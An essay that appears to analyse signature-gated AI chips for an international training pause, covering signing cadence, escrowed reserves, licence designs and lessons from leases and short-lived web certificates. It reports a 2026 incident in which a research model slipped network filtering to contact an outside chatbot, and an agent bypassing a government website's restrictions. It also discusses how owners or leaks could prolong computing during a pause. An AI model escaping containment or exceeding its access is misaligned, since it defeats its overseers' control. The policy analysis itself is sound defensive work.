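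Delivery and testing also shorten the grace period. Suppose a courier takes two days to bring signatures to an air-gapped site, which then tests each one on a few chips for a day. With daily signing and seven-day validity, the site has three days of grace instead of six, and signer failures would stop its chips about once every 11 years.

### What frequent signing costs

Signing daily instead of weekly raises the number of times a body uses its key from 52 to 365 a year. IANA gathers several people in a secure room four times a year to use the internet's root key, and doing so every day would be exhausting. A signer on a daily schedule would probably automate the process by connecting its hardware security module to a computer that requests signatures on a timer. An intruder who took over that computer could request signatures too.

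If officials meet every week to sign, they have a regular occasion to ask whether AI development should continue. Signing automatically on a timer removes that occasion, and after a few years the officials may have forgotten how to turn the timer off. It would help to separate signing from review. A machine could sign every day while officials met monthly to review whether it should continue.

Every new message is another chance to trigger a bug. Suppose one signature in 10,000 has a flaw that crashes the checking software on every chip. Weekly signing would produce such a signature about once every 190 years, and daily signing about once every 27 years. The grace period would not help if the crash stopped the chips immediately. These crashes should be much rarer if the message format stays the same every day and only the date and signature change.

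Some chips would also run out of memory. Petrie's 2024 design uses up a fuse for each licence, so 100 free fuses would last only 100 days with daily licences.

Frequent signing would wear out another of Petrie's designs in a different way. This security block uses no cryptography, as insurance in case someone breaks the usual methods. The block and the authorizer share a secret string of 10,000 random bits. For each licence, the block requests the bits at 50 positions in the string, and the authorizer must reply with them. Each reply reveals up to 50 bits to anyone listening.

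Petrie therefore suggests monthly licences for these blocks. He allows for about 100 licences in five years, including some for restarts, which would reveal at most half of the secret. To forge a licence, an attacker would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits. That would take roughly 33 million attempts, or about a year if the block allowed one attempt a second. With daily licences, the whole secret could be exposed after 200 days.

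A chip could combine these monthly blocks with others that need a licence every day. The chip works only if all its blocks do, so it would stop when the daily licences ran out, and the monthly blocks would not delay a pause. However, a late monthly licence could stop the chip by accident, even if the daily licences arrived on time.

### Signatures made in advance

Signers could avoid much of the daily work by making dated signatures in advance, as IANA does for the DNS root, and keeping them in escrow. Someone would release one on each scheduled date, so a broken signing machine would do no harm until the reserve ran out.

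With ten-day repairs, always keeping 13 weekly signatures in reserve, each valid for seven days, would reduce stops from 2.2 a year to less than one in 4,000 years. But this estimate includes only failures that prevent signing. Stops would be much more common in practice, because whoever releases the signatures can also lose access to them or be told to wait.

To start a pause, the signers would have to withhold or destroy the reserve signatures. If somebody leaked them, chips could keep running for up to 14 weeks. Withheld signatures could still be stolen, or used by anyone with the authority to end the pause early. Destroying them is safer, but the signers can't easily prove that no other copies exist. Destroying them would also remove the quickest way to restart the chips if a key were lost during the pause.

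Under a 3-of-3 rule, each body should store only its own signatures. One body could then start a pause by destroying the signatures it has stored, and leaks from the other two would not be enough to run a chip. If the three bodies instead combined their signatures in advance and gave them to one custodian, a single theft could defeat the pause.

A two-week reserve would cover most broken machines and cancelled meetings, and a leak would delay a pause by only two weeks. A 13-week reserve would also have covered the 71-day interruption in aid to Syria, but a leak would delay a pause by 13 weeks. Schemes that use random nonces can't hold a reserve in escrow.

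### Licences that owners save up

Chip owners can build reserves by saving licences that have no expiry date. Regulators could allow one spare even if they demanded proof that chips had used their old licences, as Petrie proposes. A chip with one weekly licence in use and another in storage can run for up to 14 days without a delivery, and it normally has at least seven days left. This gives about the same protection as weekly signatures with 14-day validity, and the same delay before a pause.

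That delay assumes the owner runs the chips continuously. In Petrie's 2025 design, a block's allowance falls only when the block does work, so an idle chip keeps its allowance as long as the power stays on. Suppose a pause begins when an owner's 100,000 chips have an average of 3.5 days of work left. The owner could run them all for about 3.5 days, or run 10,000 at a time for 35 days. The total computing is the same, but the second option would keep a smaller training run going for a month after the pause was supposed to start.

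Meters limit how much computing owners can do during a pause, but they don't fix the date when that computing must end. An expiry date does both, but it needs a trustworthy clock. A chip could have both a meter and an expiry date, and stop at whichever limit it reached first. Owners then couldn't make a licence last past its expiry date by using their chips less, but a faulty clock could stop the chips by accident.

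### Ten-second leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) deals with a similar choice. It describes how workstations can keep local copies of files from a central server without using outdated versions. The server gives each workstation a lease, which is a promise that nobody will change the file for a set time without that workstation's approval. When somebody wants to change the file, the server asks every workstation with a lease to agree. If one doesn't answer, perhaps because it has crashed, the server waits only until that workstation's lease expires.

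Longer leases need fewer renewal messages but cause longer waits when a workstation crashes. Using measurements from a system at Stanford University, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease would cut this extra traffic to 10% of what the server would handle without leases. Total traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases would save little more. They recommended about ten seconds.

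For popular files that rarely change, they proposed something very close to a broadcast signature. The server would regularly send all workstations one message renewing their leases on these files. To change a file, the server would leave it out of the next message and wait for the existing leases to expire, without having to contact workstations individually.

Gray and Cheriton's conclusion that short leases are best doesn't carry over to AI chips, because an expired lease does little harm in their system. A workstation sends one more message and usually gets an answer within milliseconds. They could assume that failures were too rare to affect average performance noticeably, but a worldwide chip stop would cost billions of dollars a day, so even very rare failures matter.

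Gray and Cheriton's analysis of clocks does carry over to AI chips. If a workstation's clock runs slow, the workstation keeps using a lease that the server considers expired, which can cause errors. If its clock runs fast, it only renews the lease too early. On an AI chip, a slow clock lets the chip run longer into a pause, but a fast clock can stop it by accident. Gray and Cheriton also subtract an allowance for delivery time and clock differences from every lease. Signers should do the same before deciding that a grace period is long enough.

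### Six-day certificates

Web certificates are a larger and more recent test. Browsers warn visitors away from a site whose certificate has expired, so site owners have to keep renewing them. The maximum lifetime of a certificate is falling across the industry, to 47 days by 2029, according to Helme (2026) in *Blink and you'll miss them*.

Let's Encrypt, a free certificate provider run by the non-profit ISRG, is shortening its certificates' lifetimes ahead of that deadline. Under the timetable in ISRG's *From 90 to 45*, standard certificates, which now last 90 days, will last 64 days from February 2027 and 45 days from February 2028. Site owners could choose 45-day certificates from May 2026. After checking that somebody controls a web address, ISRG relies on the result for 30 days. It is cutting this to 7 hours, so most renewals will need a new check.

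Website owners can already choose certificates that last 160 hours, or just under seven days. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* explains that a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen key and reduces the need for the older method, announcing that a certificate is no longer valid. Petrie's chips stop by default without a new signature for a similar reason.

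Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs* reports that Certbot, a program that more than 31 million websites use, renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days. This gives a 90-day certificate a grace period of 30 days, a 45-day one 15 days, and a 160-hour one 80 hours. Under the same rule, a chip with a seven-day authorization would get a new signature every three and a half days, and the model predicts one accidental stop in 40 years on that schedule.

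The gradual timetable is worth copying. Let's Encrypt is giving site owners years to prepare, tests each change about a month before applying it, and has no plans to make six-day certificates the default. Help Net Security reports that Let's Encrypt considers six-day certificates suitable for owners who have fully automated renewal. A chip regime could start with signatures that last a month or more and shorten them as the signers show they can deliver on time.

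A missed certificate renewal does less harm than a missed broadcast signature, though. If one website misses a renewal, the others keep working, and its owner can usually get a certificate from a different provider. A missed broadcast signature affects every covered chip, and no other provider can replace it. The success of short-lived certificates shows that millions of owners can install frequent renewals automatically, but it is much weaker evidence that three international bodies can produce signatures without a gap.

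### How fast does a pause have to be?

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 gives some idea of how quickly people can react. A research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network's filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

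OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In November it described a new central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the maximum time between a decision to intervene and the end of a model's output.

The system works much like a very short lease. Before a model produces more output, the software that runs it checks whether the job still has permission. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores the answers to these checks (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). If the central system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, requests fail until it recovers (凤凰网, *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, 2026).

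With almost no grace period, nearly any interruption to the permission service will stop jobs by accident. OpenAI can accept this because the system covers its own research, its own engineers can repair it, and a false stop doesn't cut off customers who use its released models. But applying the same 35 seconds to every AI chip in the world would be reckless.

Signature-gated chips are therefore a poor way to deal with a single dangerous model. A seven-day authorization lasts about 17,000 times as long as 35 seconds. A model breaking into other computers could do a lot of damage in a week, so companies still need ways to stop their own systems immediately. Signatures are more useful afterwards, when governments want to stop every company for months, including those that want to continue.

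Deciding on a worldwide pause will probably take longer than carrying it out. Even within OpenAI, the August procedures allow 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 to check whether it is false before staff must pause a run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). News of an incident can also take months to reach a government. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June 2026 and that the authorities learned of it only in September.

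If the signing bodies need two weeks to meet and vote, chips with daily signing and seven-day validity stop at most 21 days after the first call for a pause. Cutting the validity to two days reduces that to 16 days but causes about 150 times as many accidental stops. Deciding a week sooner would save seven days instead of five and cause no additional stops from late signatures.

Buterin wants a pause of one to two years. If chips kept running for seven days after signatures stopped, the delay would take up about 2% of a one-year pause. That seems tolerable, but owners might use those days to finish training a dangerous model. If training runs last 90 days and their starting dates are evenly spread, about 8% of the runs in progress would finish within seven days, and a third would finish within 30 days. This favours validity periods of one or two weeks over a month, at least once the signers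 have shown that they are reliable.

The signers could normally sign every day with 14-day validity, and shorten the validity to three days when AI developments looked alarming. Under a 3-of-3 rule, any one body could force this change by refusing to sign anything valid for longer than three days. Chips would still hold signatures from before the change, so the longest possible delay before a pause would fall by one day each day, from 14 days to three over 11 days. The signers would therefore have to shorten the validity before they were sure they wanted a pause. If repairs took one day, each month at three-day validity would carry about a 2% chance of an accidental stop, at a time when governments would be most likely to mistake it for an attack.
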